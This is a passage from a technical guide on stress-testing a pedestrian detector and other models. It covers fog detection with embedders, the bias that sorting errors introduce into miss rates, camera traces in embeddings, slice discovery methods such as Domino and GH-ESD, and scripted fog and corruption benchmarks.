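*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports a more recent test on real fog. It used 800 images from northern Europe, with 100 for each combination of four kinds of weather and day or night. The smaller model Qwen3-VL-8B recognised fog as follows:

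| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |

The model only had to answer "fog", not say how dense it was, so it missed most of the light fog at night. Faint signs of rain cause the same problem. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), an earlier Qwen model recognised every snowy scene but classified some rainy ones as clear.

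A yes-or-no answer gives the tester no threshold to adjust. One remedy is to ask for a grade, such as none, slight, moderate or dense, and flag everything from "slight" upward. Asking about every image can also use a lot of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The best set of questions from Ünal and colleagues used about 24,500 tokens of text per image, plus five copies of the image, which comes to over 1.2 billion text tokens for 50,000 images. A question about fog alone would be far shorter, but it still makes sense to have an embedder pick several hundred candidates and ask the question only about those.

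These methods generally combine well. A text prompt can supply the first few fog images, which then serve as examples for a neighbour search. Once a person has checked a few hundred of the results, there are enough labels to train a probe.

### What sorting errors do to the miss rate

Suppose an embedder finds 80% of the 200 fog images and wrongly flags 1% of the 49,800 others. It returns 160 images with fog and 498 without. If each image contains one pedestrian and the pedestrian detector misses 20% of those in fog and 2% of the rest, it misses 32 in the foggy images and about 10 in the others. Treating all 658 images as foggy would give a miss rate of 42 in 658, or 6.4%, instead of 20%.

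The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are so many more images without fog. If *s* is the share of fog in the test set, *t* the share of fog images that the embedder finds and *f* the share of other images that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged images that show fog = *s* × *t* / (*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

Only 24% of the flagged images here show fog. To raise that share to 90% while still finding 160 fog images, the embedder could wrongly flag at most 18 of the 49,800 other images, or about one in 2,800, and few sorting methods are that accurate.

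The tester could correct the 6.4% by arithmetic. If 24% of the flagged images show fog and the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in the rest, it must miss about 20% in fog. But the wrongly flagged images probably show drizzle, glare or smeared lenses, which also make pedestrians harder to see, so they are not a random selection. If the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and 6% in the wrongly flagged images, a correction that still assumes 2% for those images puts the rate in fog at about 32%.

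Checking the 658 images by hand is safer and takes less than an hour. It removes the dilution, since only the 160 real fog images remain, but it doesn't recover the 40 that the embedder missed. In very dense fog, an image may be too blank to resemble a street, so the embedder may miss it. Suppose the 40 missed images show the densest fog and the detector misses half of the pedestrians in them. Those 20 misses drop out of the count, leaving 20 in 160, so the tester reports a miss rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 20%.

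The bias can also make the miss rate look too high. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that sorting images by asking a model questions mainly overlooks light fog. In a test set with 100 daytime images of dense fog and 100 of light fog, that model would find 96 of the dense fog images and 56 of the light fog images. If the detector misses 36% of pedestrians in dense fog and 4% in light fog, its true miss rate is 20%, but in the images found it is 24%. The direction of the bias depends on the sorting method and on the light, so a tester can't assume that a biased segment will overstate the miss rate.

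A lower threshold reduces the possible bias but creates more work. The table below adds a strict and a loose threshold to the example, with invented error rates. It assumes that the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in the fog images the embedder finds at each threshold. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible true miss rates, which occur if the detector misses none or all of the pedestrians in the fog images the embedder doesn't find.

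| Threshold | Fog images found | Others flagged | Miss rate without checking | Checking time | True miss rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 50 | 14.0% | 13 minutes | 10% to 60% |
| Middle | 160 | 498 | 6.4% | 55 minutes | 16% to 36% |
| Loose | 190 | 2,490 | 3.3% | 3.7 hours | 19% to 24% |

The loose threshold is clearly the best if the results are checked. Otherwise, the strict one comes closest to the true rate. For a condition that ranks high for harm, the narrower range is worth four hours of checking.

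In practice the tester doesn't know that the total is 200. Randomly sampling the unflagged images hardly helps, because at the middle threshold only about one in 1,200 shows fog. Checking images just below the threshold is more efficient, because most of the missed fog is likely to be there. The tester can also estimate the total by comparing two sources. Suppose the embedder finds 160 fog images, the car's fog-lamp log identifies 150, and 120 appear in both. If the two sources miss images independently, the total is about 160 × 150 / 120 = 200. The true total is probably higher, because both sources tend to miss the same images. Thin fog is harder for the embedder to detect and also gives drivers less reason to switch on the lamps.

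Once the fog images are grouped together, the specification requires sorting them by visibility. A sensor on the car or at a nearby weather station can measure visibility in metres. If neither reading is available, a landmark at a known distance can show whether visibility was above or below a given limit.

### Traces of the camera

An embedding also reflects how a camera recorded the image and how software stored it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 embedders for such traces. They trained linear probes to recognise, from the embedding alone, which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone and how much it had been sharpened or resized, though the differences were often too small to see. Embedders trained on images with captions, as CLIP was, could exceed 80% accuracy on all three tasks, compared with 17%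 by chance for compression and 33% for the other two.

Recognising the make of camera is harder to test fairly, because owners of different cameras may photograph different things. Ramos and colleagues therefore blacked out 95% of each picture to hide its subject. With every caption-trained embedder, a probe still picked the right make out of nine more than 20% of the time, and with some it did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

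These traces affect which images lie close together. For one version of CLIP, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not, compared with at most 58% for embedders trained without captions. Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used the first picture of each to search for the second among pictures of other objects and scenes. The search succeeded less often when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the first picture. With one embedder, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85%.

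Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, trace the effect to the training data. In a large collection of captioned images, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a network can use the marks left by the lens as a clue to the subject. To test this explanation, they gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting and varied how many of its images used that setting. Networks trained with a stronger link between class and compression relied more on compression, and probes could read it from them more accurately. These networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the experiment had not varied. This is good evidence that the training data causes the effect, although the results on how easily a probe could read the traces were less conclusive for caption-trained networks.

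The traces are useful for some sorting tasks. If a hospital's files no longer record which scanner produced each image, a probe trained on a few hundred images of known origin may be able to identify the scanner. Similar probes may be able to pick out images that were heavily compressed or taken with an ageing lens.

Probes can mislead when most examples of a condition happen to come from the same camera. Suppose two cars recorded the street images, and 90% of the labelled fog examples come from the second car because it was out on foggy mornings. A probe can then score well by recognising the second car's camera. In the full test set, it will flag that car's clear images and miss fog recorded by the first car. A tester can detect this by counting how often the probe flags clear images from each car, and can prevent it by using equal numbers of foggy and clear examples from each. Artificial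 fog in the training examples carries a similar risk, because the probe may learn to recognise the program that generated it.

Another defence is to choose an embedder that carries fewer traces. Those trained without labels or captions, such as DINOv2, were among the least sensitive, but they have no text encoder, so they work only with probes and neighbours. Stojnić and colleagues found that extra colour changes, blur and conversion to grey during training also reduce the traces. To an already trained embedder, they added a single layer trained to hide the compression setting. This reduced other traces too, without making the embedder worse at recognising subjects. A tester who wants to sort by scanner should leave that layer out, because it removes the information the sorting depends on.

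### Readable conditions and the model's decisions

A condition that a probe can easily read from an embedding doesn't necessarily affect every model built on that embedder. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for embedders of heart and brain recordings, where the condition is the device or the electrode setup and the task is to separate normal recordings from abnormal ones.

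Their test compares two simple classifiers that use the same embeddings. They trained the "exposed" one on data in which the recording condition goes together with the diagnosis, for example because one device recorded most of the healthy patients. The "control" was trained on the same data, weighted so that condition and diagnosis were unrelated. They then scored both on the same test recordings under two weightings. One kept the link between condition and diagnosis as it was in training, and the other reversed it. Each classifier's drop is its AUC with the link kept minus its AUC with the link reversed, and

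excess vulnerability = drop of the exposed classifier − drop of the control.

For brain recordings, Mussabayeva and colleagues could create the link themselves. These recordings measure voltages against a reference, and software can recalculate them for a different reference without changing anything about the patient. When the link was reversed, the exposed classifier lost about 0.2 of AUC more than the control, which was unaffected. Changing only the reference altered the exposed classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control. Both classifiers received the same embeddings, so information about the reference was equally available to both, but only the exposed classifier had come to depend on it.

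Readability doesn't correctly rank embedders by excess vulnerability. In a test on 8,888 heart recordings from two devices, a probe separated the devices among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUC of 0.96 using the embedder ECGFounder and 0.90 using CLEF-Small. Yet excess vulnerability was lower with ECGFounder (0.023) than with CLEF-Small (0.060). On another pair of devices, which had almost no link with the diagnosis, ECGFounder's excess vulnerability was practically zero. These figures don't isolate the effect of the hardware, because the devices also recorded different patients in different years. A classifier given only age, sex and year of recording had a vulnerability of 0.061.

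Removing every condition that a probe can detect would also be a mistake. Mussabayeva and colleagues removed the part of the embedding that separated the two devices. With ECGFounder, this cut the excess vulnerability by 91% with almost no loss of accuracy. With CLEF-Small, it cut the excess vulnerability by 63% but lowered the AUC by 0.039, well beyond the 0.01 they had decided to tolerate, because that part of the embedding also carried information about the diagnosis.

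How well CLIP separates foggy images from clear ones does not show whether fog harms the pedestrian detector, which is a different network. CLIP is used only to select the images, and the detector's miss rate on them is the evidence of whether fog harms it.

### Text, sound and sensor series

The same methods work for other kinds of data with a suitable embedder, but a simple rule is sometimes better. For text, *VibE* (2025) describes Errudite, a tool that selects documents by the words they contain and by their metadata. Such a rule can pick out messages with many misspellings more reliably than an embedder, which tends to group texts by topic. Using an embedder or asking a language model is more useful for conditions with no fixed vocabulary, such as sarcasm or a customer's distress.

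For sound, a tester can use a joint embedder trained on recordings and their descriptions to search for "speech with heavy traffic noise". The speaker's voice can skew the results, as the camera can with images. If all the noisy examples come from two people, the nearest neighbours may be other recordings of those two. The tester can also measure severity directly as the noise level in decibels.

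A sensor series first has to be cut into windows, such as a day of electricity demand or ten seconds of a heartbeat recording. Heat waves can then be found with a rule on the temperature column, without an embedder. No column records whether an electrode is loose, so a probe trained on the embeddings of labelled windows is more practical for that condition.

Windows from one person or machine resemble each other, just as images from one video do. One of the brain-recording collections that Mussabayeva and colleagues used has 15,312 test segments from only four people, and treating those segments as independent would have made the margins of error 14 to 31 times too narrow. The 200 fog images may come from only three or four mornings, so the tester should record the number of drives as well as the number of images.

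## Finding failing groups that nobody named in advance

An embedder can find foggy images only after somebody thinks to look for fog. In the running example, the detector misses 40 pedestrians in fog and 996 elsewhere. Those 996 may be scattered at random, or many of them may share a feature that nobody listed. Suppose 3,000 of the 50,000 images show a person pushing a bicycle, and the detector misses 10% of these people. That would be 300 misses, more than seven times as many as in fog. The miss rate for everyone else in clear air would then be about 1.5%.

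The simplest way to find such a group is to look through the errors. In a random sample of 20 misses, about six would show bicycles, so an attentive person might notice the pattern, but on average fewer than one would show fog. Slice discovery automates this by searching the test data for groups with high error that nobody named in advance.

### How Domino groups errors

Earlier programs had searched embeddings for clusters of errors, but many later methods build on or are compared with the version in *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The program, also called Domino, embeds every test image, usually with a model that handles both images and text, such as CLIP. It then sorts the images into groups and describes each group in words.

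The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from several overlapping groups and estimates what each group looks like. Domino describes a group by the centre and spread of its embeddings, the share of its images with each correct label, and the share for which the tested model gives each answer. For the pedestrian detector, every label is "pedestrian" and the answer is either "found" or "missed". The program adjusts the groups to make this quantity as large as possible:

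log-likelihood = sum over images *i* of log( sum over groups *j* of *p*ⱼ × *N*ⱼ(*z*ᵢ) × [*L*ⱼ(*y*ᵢ) × *A*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ)]^*γ* ).

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of all images that belong to group *j*, and *N*ⱼ(*z*ᵢ) measures how well the embedding *z*ᵢ fits a bell curve around the group's centre. *L*ⱼ(*y*ᵢ) is the share of the group with the same label as image *i*, and *A*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ) is the share with the same answer. The program estimates how likely each image is to belong to each group, recalculates the groups from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the result settles.

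The weight *γ* sets how much the similarity of the model's results counts, relative to the similarity of the images, when forming groups. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in the first and 4% in the second. One missed pedestrian has an embedding that fits the second group 1,000 times better. With *γ* = 1, the miss favours the first group by a factor of only ten, so the image stays in the second at odds of 100 to 1. With *γ* = 10, that factor becomes ten billion, and the image moves to the first group even though it looks more like the images in the second.

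Eyuboglu and colleagues set *γ* to 10. The program first shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, and each number contributes its own factor to *N*ⱼ, so a single factor for the answer would have little effect without extra weight. The researchers advise lowering *γ* if the images in a group seem to have nothing in common, and raising it if the model does no worse on the group than on other images.

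Domino fits 25 groups and scores each one by comparing the share of each answer the model gives with the share of images that have that label, then adding up the differences. It returns the groups with the highest scores. A group made up only of the fog images would score 0.4, because 20% of its answers are "missed" when none should be, and 20% too few are "found". The bicycle group would score 0.2. If a classifier has two possible answers, a group with as many false alarms as misses scores zero because the two cancel out. Domino reduces this risk by starting from groups in which nearly all images have the same label and the same answer.

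To describe a group, the program takes the group's average embedding and subtracts the average for its most common class. For photographs, it then compares the result with the text embeddings of up to 10,000 phrases and returns the closest one, so it can't return "fog" unless "fog" is among the phrases.

### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Spotlight, which partly inspired Domino, searches the embedding space for regions where the model's loss is high, one region at a time. Loss measures only how wrong an answer is, so Spotlight can't tell a false alarm from a miss. It also needs a minimum region size to keep it from settling on a handful of images. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Spotlight's developers recommend 2% of the data. In the running example that is 1,000 images, five times the number that show fog.

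PlaneSpot uses the numbers in the tested model's last hidden layer instead of a separate embedder. It appends the model's confidence in its answer and fits a mixture model to the result. It then ranks groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. The bicycle group would score 30 (10% of 300 errors) and a pure fog group 8 (20% of 40 errors). A group of 10,000 images taken at dusk, with an error rate of 3%, would have 300 errors and score 9, which puts it above fog. This order suits a team that wants to remove as many errors as possible, but it tends to rank rare conditions low. Domino's ranking ignores size and would put fog first, if Domino had formed a fog group.

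### How many planted segments Domino found

Testers can't easily judge a slice discovery method on ordinary data, because nobody knows which segments it should find. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore took photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings that already had detailed labels, and altered the data so that a model trained on it would do badly on a known segment. They made the segment rare, linked the label with a misleading clue such as a chest drain, or gave the segment wrong labels. They kept the 1,235 cases in which the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower in the segment.

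Domino found the planted segment in 36% of these cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the misses may be harmless, because a trained model can have other weak segments that nobody planted, and Domino may have returned one of those. When the researchers simulated a model's errors and confined the weakness to the planted segment, the scores were often higher.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the choice of embedder had a large effect on precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical examples that belong to the planted segment. On photographs with trained models, CLIP and an embedder that uses images alone did equally well, and both scored nearly 15 points higher than the tested model's own internal numbers. The gap was much smaller where the model relied on a misleading clue, since such a model has to represent the clue internally. With simulated errors,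 embedders trained on medical data together with doctors' reports scored 0.77 on X-rays, compared with 0.70 for the best image-only embedder, and 0.70 on brain recordings, compared with 0.53 for an embedder trained without reports.

The mixture model helped most with rare and wrongly labelled segments in photographs, where its precision was about twice that of the next-best method. On segments with a misleading clue, sorting the images by label and answer worked better. Sorting takes minutes, so it makes sense to try it first.

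Rare segments were the hardest to find, even though they weren't very rare, at between 1% and 10% of their class. Only 202 of the 1,235 cases involved them. Fog makes up 0.4% of the images in the running example, and many dangerous conditions are rarer. A condition that appears in one image in 10,000 would supply only five of the 50,000 images. With 25 groups, the average group would contain 2,000 images, so the 200 fog images could easily end up in a larger group of grey, low-contrast scenes. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in the other 1,800 images, the group's overall miss rate is 3.8%, which would not attract much attention.

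These methods cannot find a condition that is absent from the data, such as fog with 30 metres of visibility. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Domino's output is a set of images, and someone has to decide what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a network to report which objects appear in everyday photographs, then looked for failures on five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they used the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four groups of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 groups.

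The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 20 images from each of 12 groups and wrote one hypothesis per group about where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza", for a total of 180 hypotheses. Three students saw each group, and they didn't know which method had produced it.

Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to find images that matched each hypothesis and checked the matches by hand. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the rest. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 points lower than on typical images of the same object. The first column of results shows this check, and the next two show alternatives.

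| Source of the images | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all images of the object | Correct, same comparison with a different search | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |

The order was the same in all three checks, but the percentages depended heavily on how the researchers chose the images. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant in every check. PlaneSpot's lead could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that PlaneSpot helps people form correct hypotheses. The results also come from one model and five familiar objects. A radiologist reading X-rays might do better than these students, or might see patterns that aren't there.

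Participants found the groups from both methods easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06, indistinguishable from zero). Of the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two methods. All three participants gave the same description for only a quarter of these groups, and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

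Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the algorithms select images. The programs search for images with errors, so they may pick the errors out of a group on which the model does well overall. Suppose 1,000 images in the running example show people with umbrellas, and the detector misses 20 of them, or 2%, which is the same as its average rate. If a program shows only those 20 images, anyone looking at them will conclude that the detector fails on people with umbrellas. That conclusion is wrong, because the detector found the other 980 people with umbrellas, whom the program didn't show. A high *γ* in Domino makes this mistake more likely, since it groups missed pedestrians separately from similar ones that the detector found.

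### Checking a hypothesis on fresh data

The remedy is to treat each description as a guess and measure the miss rate on images not used to produce it. Before the search, the tester divides the test set into two halves, keeping all images from the same drive together. The program searches one half. The tester then collects every image in the other half that fits the description, including those in which the detector found the pedestrian.

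| Hypothesis | Matching images in the second half | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an umbrella | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| Dense fog | 100 | 20 | 20% |

These are the numbers to expect if each kind of image divides evenly. The umbrella hypothesis fails, and the other two hold up.

The study's own check fell short of this standard because it drew its images from the same pool that the programs had searched. Errors that had prompted a hypothesis could therefore be counted as evidence for it. If a check on 40 images with umbrellas included eight of the original misses, for example, the miss rate would be at least 20%. Johnson and colleagues did take other precautions worth copying. They wrote down rules for deciding whether an image matched a description, and the people who applied the rules couldn't see whether the model had been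 right.

It's also safer to choose images for the check by setting a loose similarity threshold, having a person remove the false matches, and then either keeping all the rest or drawing from them at random. An embedder's top matches alone can make the tested model look too accurate. When Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve photographs of broccoli, the tested model recognised the broccoli in 88% of the top 100 results, but in only 58% of all broccoli images. CLIP probably ranks clear, typical views highest, and these are easy for the tested model too.

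A cut-off of 20 points suits a model that fails on a quarter of all images, but it is too high for the pedestrian detector. With that cut-off, a tester would reject the fog hypothesis because the miss rate in fog is only 18 points higher, even though it is ten times as high. The 5% limit from the specification is a better test. A tester who checks dozens of hypotheses also has to correct for the few that will pass by chance.

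Halving the test set leaves few examples of a rare condition for the check, in this case only 100 fog images. The alternative is to search the whole test set and then collect new images for each promising hypothesis, for example from unlabelled footage. People then need to mark pedestrians only in the footage that matches the hypothesis.

As in any stratified test, confirming that a group fails more often doesn't identify the cause. If the detector misses more people with umbrellas, the cause might be rain rather than the umbrellas. The group can still go into the specification as a named condition with its own threshold.

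### Starting from hypotheses

A later method, *GH-ESD* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), reverses Domino's order: it generates hypotheses first and then tests them. A language model lists situations in which the task is likely to be hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also describes parts of sampled images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1, based on how strongly it favours answering "yes" over "no".

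GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. This deals with the umbrella problem, because every person with an umbrella gets a high score, whether or not the detector found them, and the miss rate doesn't rise with the score. The method also scores individual objects instead of whole images, because an error on one pedestrian in a street scene is weak evidence about the others.

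To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues collected the errors of several detectors on about 12,000 images. Experts defined 21 failing groups for object detection, and other people spent 1,500 hours labelling the images for these groups and for a similar set for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. On the detection groups, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73. The best competitor, HiBug2, which searches for combinations of tags such as "occluded" and "night", reached 0.63. GH-ESD needed only 102 hypotheses, of which 74% were related to a real failing group, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% were. These percentages call for some caution because the language model used to judge them also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses.

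The benchmark is also easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's answer with the correct one for every object outside the defined groups. This removed the scattered errors that would make failing groups harder to find. In the running example, about two-thirds of the misses belong to neither the fog nor the bicycle group.

GH-ESD's results also depend mainly on the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, those from the images alone 0.21, and both together 0.73. The method is very good at listing likely conditions but much weaker at finding unexpected ones. Rare conditions are also hard to test. The program could neither confirm nor reject "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search can't go beyond the dataset and that the list of hypotheses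 may be incomplete.

### Adding reports and records

Besides the X-ray itself, hospitals often have the radiologist's report and metadata, such as the angle from which staff took the image. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) keeps Domino's mixture model but gives it a longer embedding that joins all three. To describe a group, it lists words that appear more often in the records of the group's errors than in those of correctly classified cases.

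They planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray models and repeated each test 100 times. In the rare case, the model had to recognise an enlarged heart, and only 2% of the training images with this condition showed the chest from the side. The table gives the precision at 10, and its last row shows the share of all errors that belonged to the planted segment, without any search.

| Data in the embedding | Rare view | Misleading clue | Wrong labels |
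|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Metadata | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| No search | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The gain in the rare case is real but less impressive than it looks. The metadata alone score 0.91 because they record the viewing angle, and a tester with such a record could calculate the error rate for each angle directly. The full combination made no difference when the model relied on a misleading clue, and it did worse than no search when the labels were wrong.

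The test sets were small and unusually rich in failures. Each had 300 images, and 60 of them (20%) came from the planted segment. When Liu and colleagues raised that share to 30% in the tests with wrong labels, every version improved significantly. That suggests the method would struggle if the share were only 0.4%. In a single trial run where the program grouped only the misclassified images, precision more than doubled for nearly all types of embedding.

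### Grouping by concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on grouping misclassified images. The method works on a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named features, or concepts, and then derives its answer from those predictions alone. For example, a model that tells land birds from water birds might first predict "medium size" and "lake in the background".

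For each misclassified image, the program switches one concept at a time on or off and measures how much the model's answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and groups the errors by the model's confidence in those concepts. To explain a group, it finds the concepts that, if changed, would most likely move an image out of it. The explanation comes from the tested model's own steps, whereas Domino takes its descriptions from CLIP, which may associate images and words in ways unrelated to the tested model.

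On the bird task, the planted weakness was that land birds usually appeared in front of land and water birds in front of water. With one way of training the model, CB-SLICE reached a precision at 10 of 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino. On average, 76% of all the images in a matched CB-SLICE group belonged to the planted segment, compared with 24% for Domino. CB-SLICE's precision was the highest in seven of eight comparisons across four datasets and nearly equal to an older method's in the eighth.

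Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 for Domino on the bird task, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72. A likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training data, in which land birds on water are scarce, rather than from the official validation set, in which bird type and background are unrelated. If so, the gap is further evidence that these methods do worse when the failing group is rare.

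CB-SLICE groups only errors, so every group it forms has an error rate of 100%, which makes a check on fresh data even more important. In the bird task, for example, the model classifies about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so "the model fails on land birds in front of water" would be a poor summary. CB-SLICE found a narrower group, land birds that the model wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, so the size error plausibly explains the misclassification. To confirm this, a tester would have to measure the error rate on new images of land birds that are easily mistaken for medium-sized ones.

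The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply the concepts. The bird images came with 112 labelled features besides the background. A team testing the pedestrian detector would have to label features such as fog, bicycles and umbrellas in thousands of images, and a feature nobody thought of could not appear in any explanation. Unless the detector is already a concept bottleneck model, the team would also have to train one, and the new model's failures may differ from those of the detector in the car.

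For this detector, a practical choice is to run Domino on half of the test set and have a language model draft further hypotheses, as GH-ESD does. Domino can find groups that no one would have listed, and the language model can name conditions too rare to form a group. The tester then runs the same check on both sets of hypotheses, using the other half of the test set. If the language model suggests a condition for which there are no images, such as fog with 30 metres of visibility, the tester has to create some.

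## Applying scripted perturbations, singly and in combination

A scripted perturbation is a short program that changes an input by a fixed rule, for example by fading distant objects into grey to imitate fog. If a specification requires tests in fog with 50 and 30 metres of visibility and the existing data include none, a tester can add the fog to 1,000 clear street images and reuse their labels, which remain correct. The same program can thicken the fog step by step, and other scripts can add darkness or a dirty lens. The results apply to real fog only as far as the scripted fog resembles it, so the tester has to know what the script does.

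### How a script makes fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) matches common scripted perturbations to their real-world causes. Random noise imitates the effect of poor light on a camera or errors in the image data, and blur imitates poor focus or a moving camera. Pixelation and JPEG compression reproduce the damage software does when it enlarges or stores images. Changes in brightness and contrast imitate different lighting, and overlays imitate snow, frost and fog.

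Fog affects a picture in two ways. It removes some of the light coming from the scene, and it scatters daylight into the camera. To add fog to clear photographs, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard formula

foggy brightness = *R* × *t* + *L* × (1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*β* × *d*).

Here *R* is the brightness of a point in the clear image, *L* is the brightness of the fog and *d* is the distance in metres. As in the earlier visibility table, *t* is the share of light that reaches the camera directly. The coefficient *β* sets the thickness of the fog and equals 2.996 divided by the visibility.

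Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres away in front of a wall 40 metres away, the visibility is 50 metres, and the fog has a brightness of 220 on a scale from 0 to 255. Then *t* is 0.30 for the pedestrian and 0.09 for the wall. The fog raises the brightness of the pedestrian's dark coat from 60 to 60 × 0.30 + 220 × 0.70 = 172, and that of the wall from 120 to 211. The difference between them shrinks from 60 to 39. A cruder script might treat the whole scene as 20 metres away.

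| Difference in brightness | Clear | Fog that depends on distance | Same fog everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat (60), pale wall (120) | 60 | 39 | 18 |
| Light coat (200), dark wall (60) | 140 | 9 | 42 |

The cruder script halves the dark coat's contrast and makes the light coat's contrast nearly five times too strong, so a detector could fail on the wrong pedestrians.

A good fog script needs the distance to every point in the picture. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated distances from pairs of photographs taken side by side, but the estimates had holes and large errors. To fix these, they divided each image into about 2,000 patches, fitted a flat surface to each patch with enough reliable distances, and copied these surfaces to nearby patches of similar colour that had too few. Any remaining error makes the simulated fog too thick or too thin. If a distance is 20% too long, the script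 draws the fog at that point as if the visibility were 42 metres instead of 50.

The *Foggy Cityscapes* images still contain visible artefacts, according to *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019). That paper and *SynFog* (2024) avoid the problem by generating the entire street on a computer, so that every distance is exact. However, a detector's errors may then come from the artificial street instead of the fog. *SynFog* uses visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, so even its densest fog is thinner than four of the five levels in the specification. A tester who reuses these images has to add the thicker levels, with a *β* of about 0.06 for 50 metres of visibility and 0.1 for 30.

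The formula also assumes that the fog is uniform and that *L* is the same everywhere, which generally holds only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them, so the tester needs a different script.

### The corruption benchmark of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich turned scripts into a standard test. They applied 15 types of damage, which they call corruptions, to the validation photographs of ImageNet at five severity levels. This produced 75 altered versions of the collection, together called ImageNet-C. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels of a corruption and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's, then

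corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

A model can get a good mCE just by being accurate on undamaged images. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore subtracts each model's error rate on clean images from every *E* and *A* before dividing. Suppose a model gets 20% of clean images wrong, and 30%, 35%, 42%, 50% and 63% at the five levels of fog. AlexNet gets 44% of clean images wrong, and 60%, 68%, 76%, 82% and 89% in fog. The corruption error is 220 / 375, or 59%. The relative version is (220 − 5 × 20) / (375 − 5 × 44), or 77%. The model makes far fewer errors than AlexNet in fog, but much of that lead already exists on clean images.

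On the real benchmark, ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. Its corruption errors ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, with 66% for fog. Yet the relative scores suggested that robustness itself had, if anything, declined since AlexNet.

These scores describe networks that are about a decade old, so they are a poor basis for judging current models. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) warns that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and a newer model may have been trained on similar damage. Later work has also used the scripts without comparing results to AlexNet. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), for example, tests surveillance detectors with noise, motion blur, snow and elastic distortion at five levels and reports their average detection scores. The fog in ImageNet-C would be unsuitable for the pedestrian detector because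 an algorithm draws it as a random cloud pattern. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) later added fog that thickens with distance, using the formula above.

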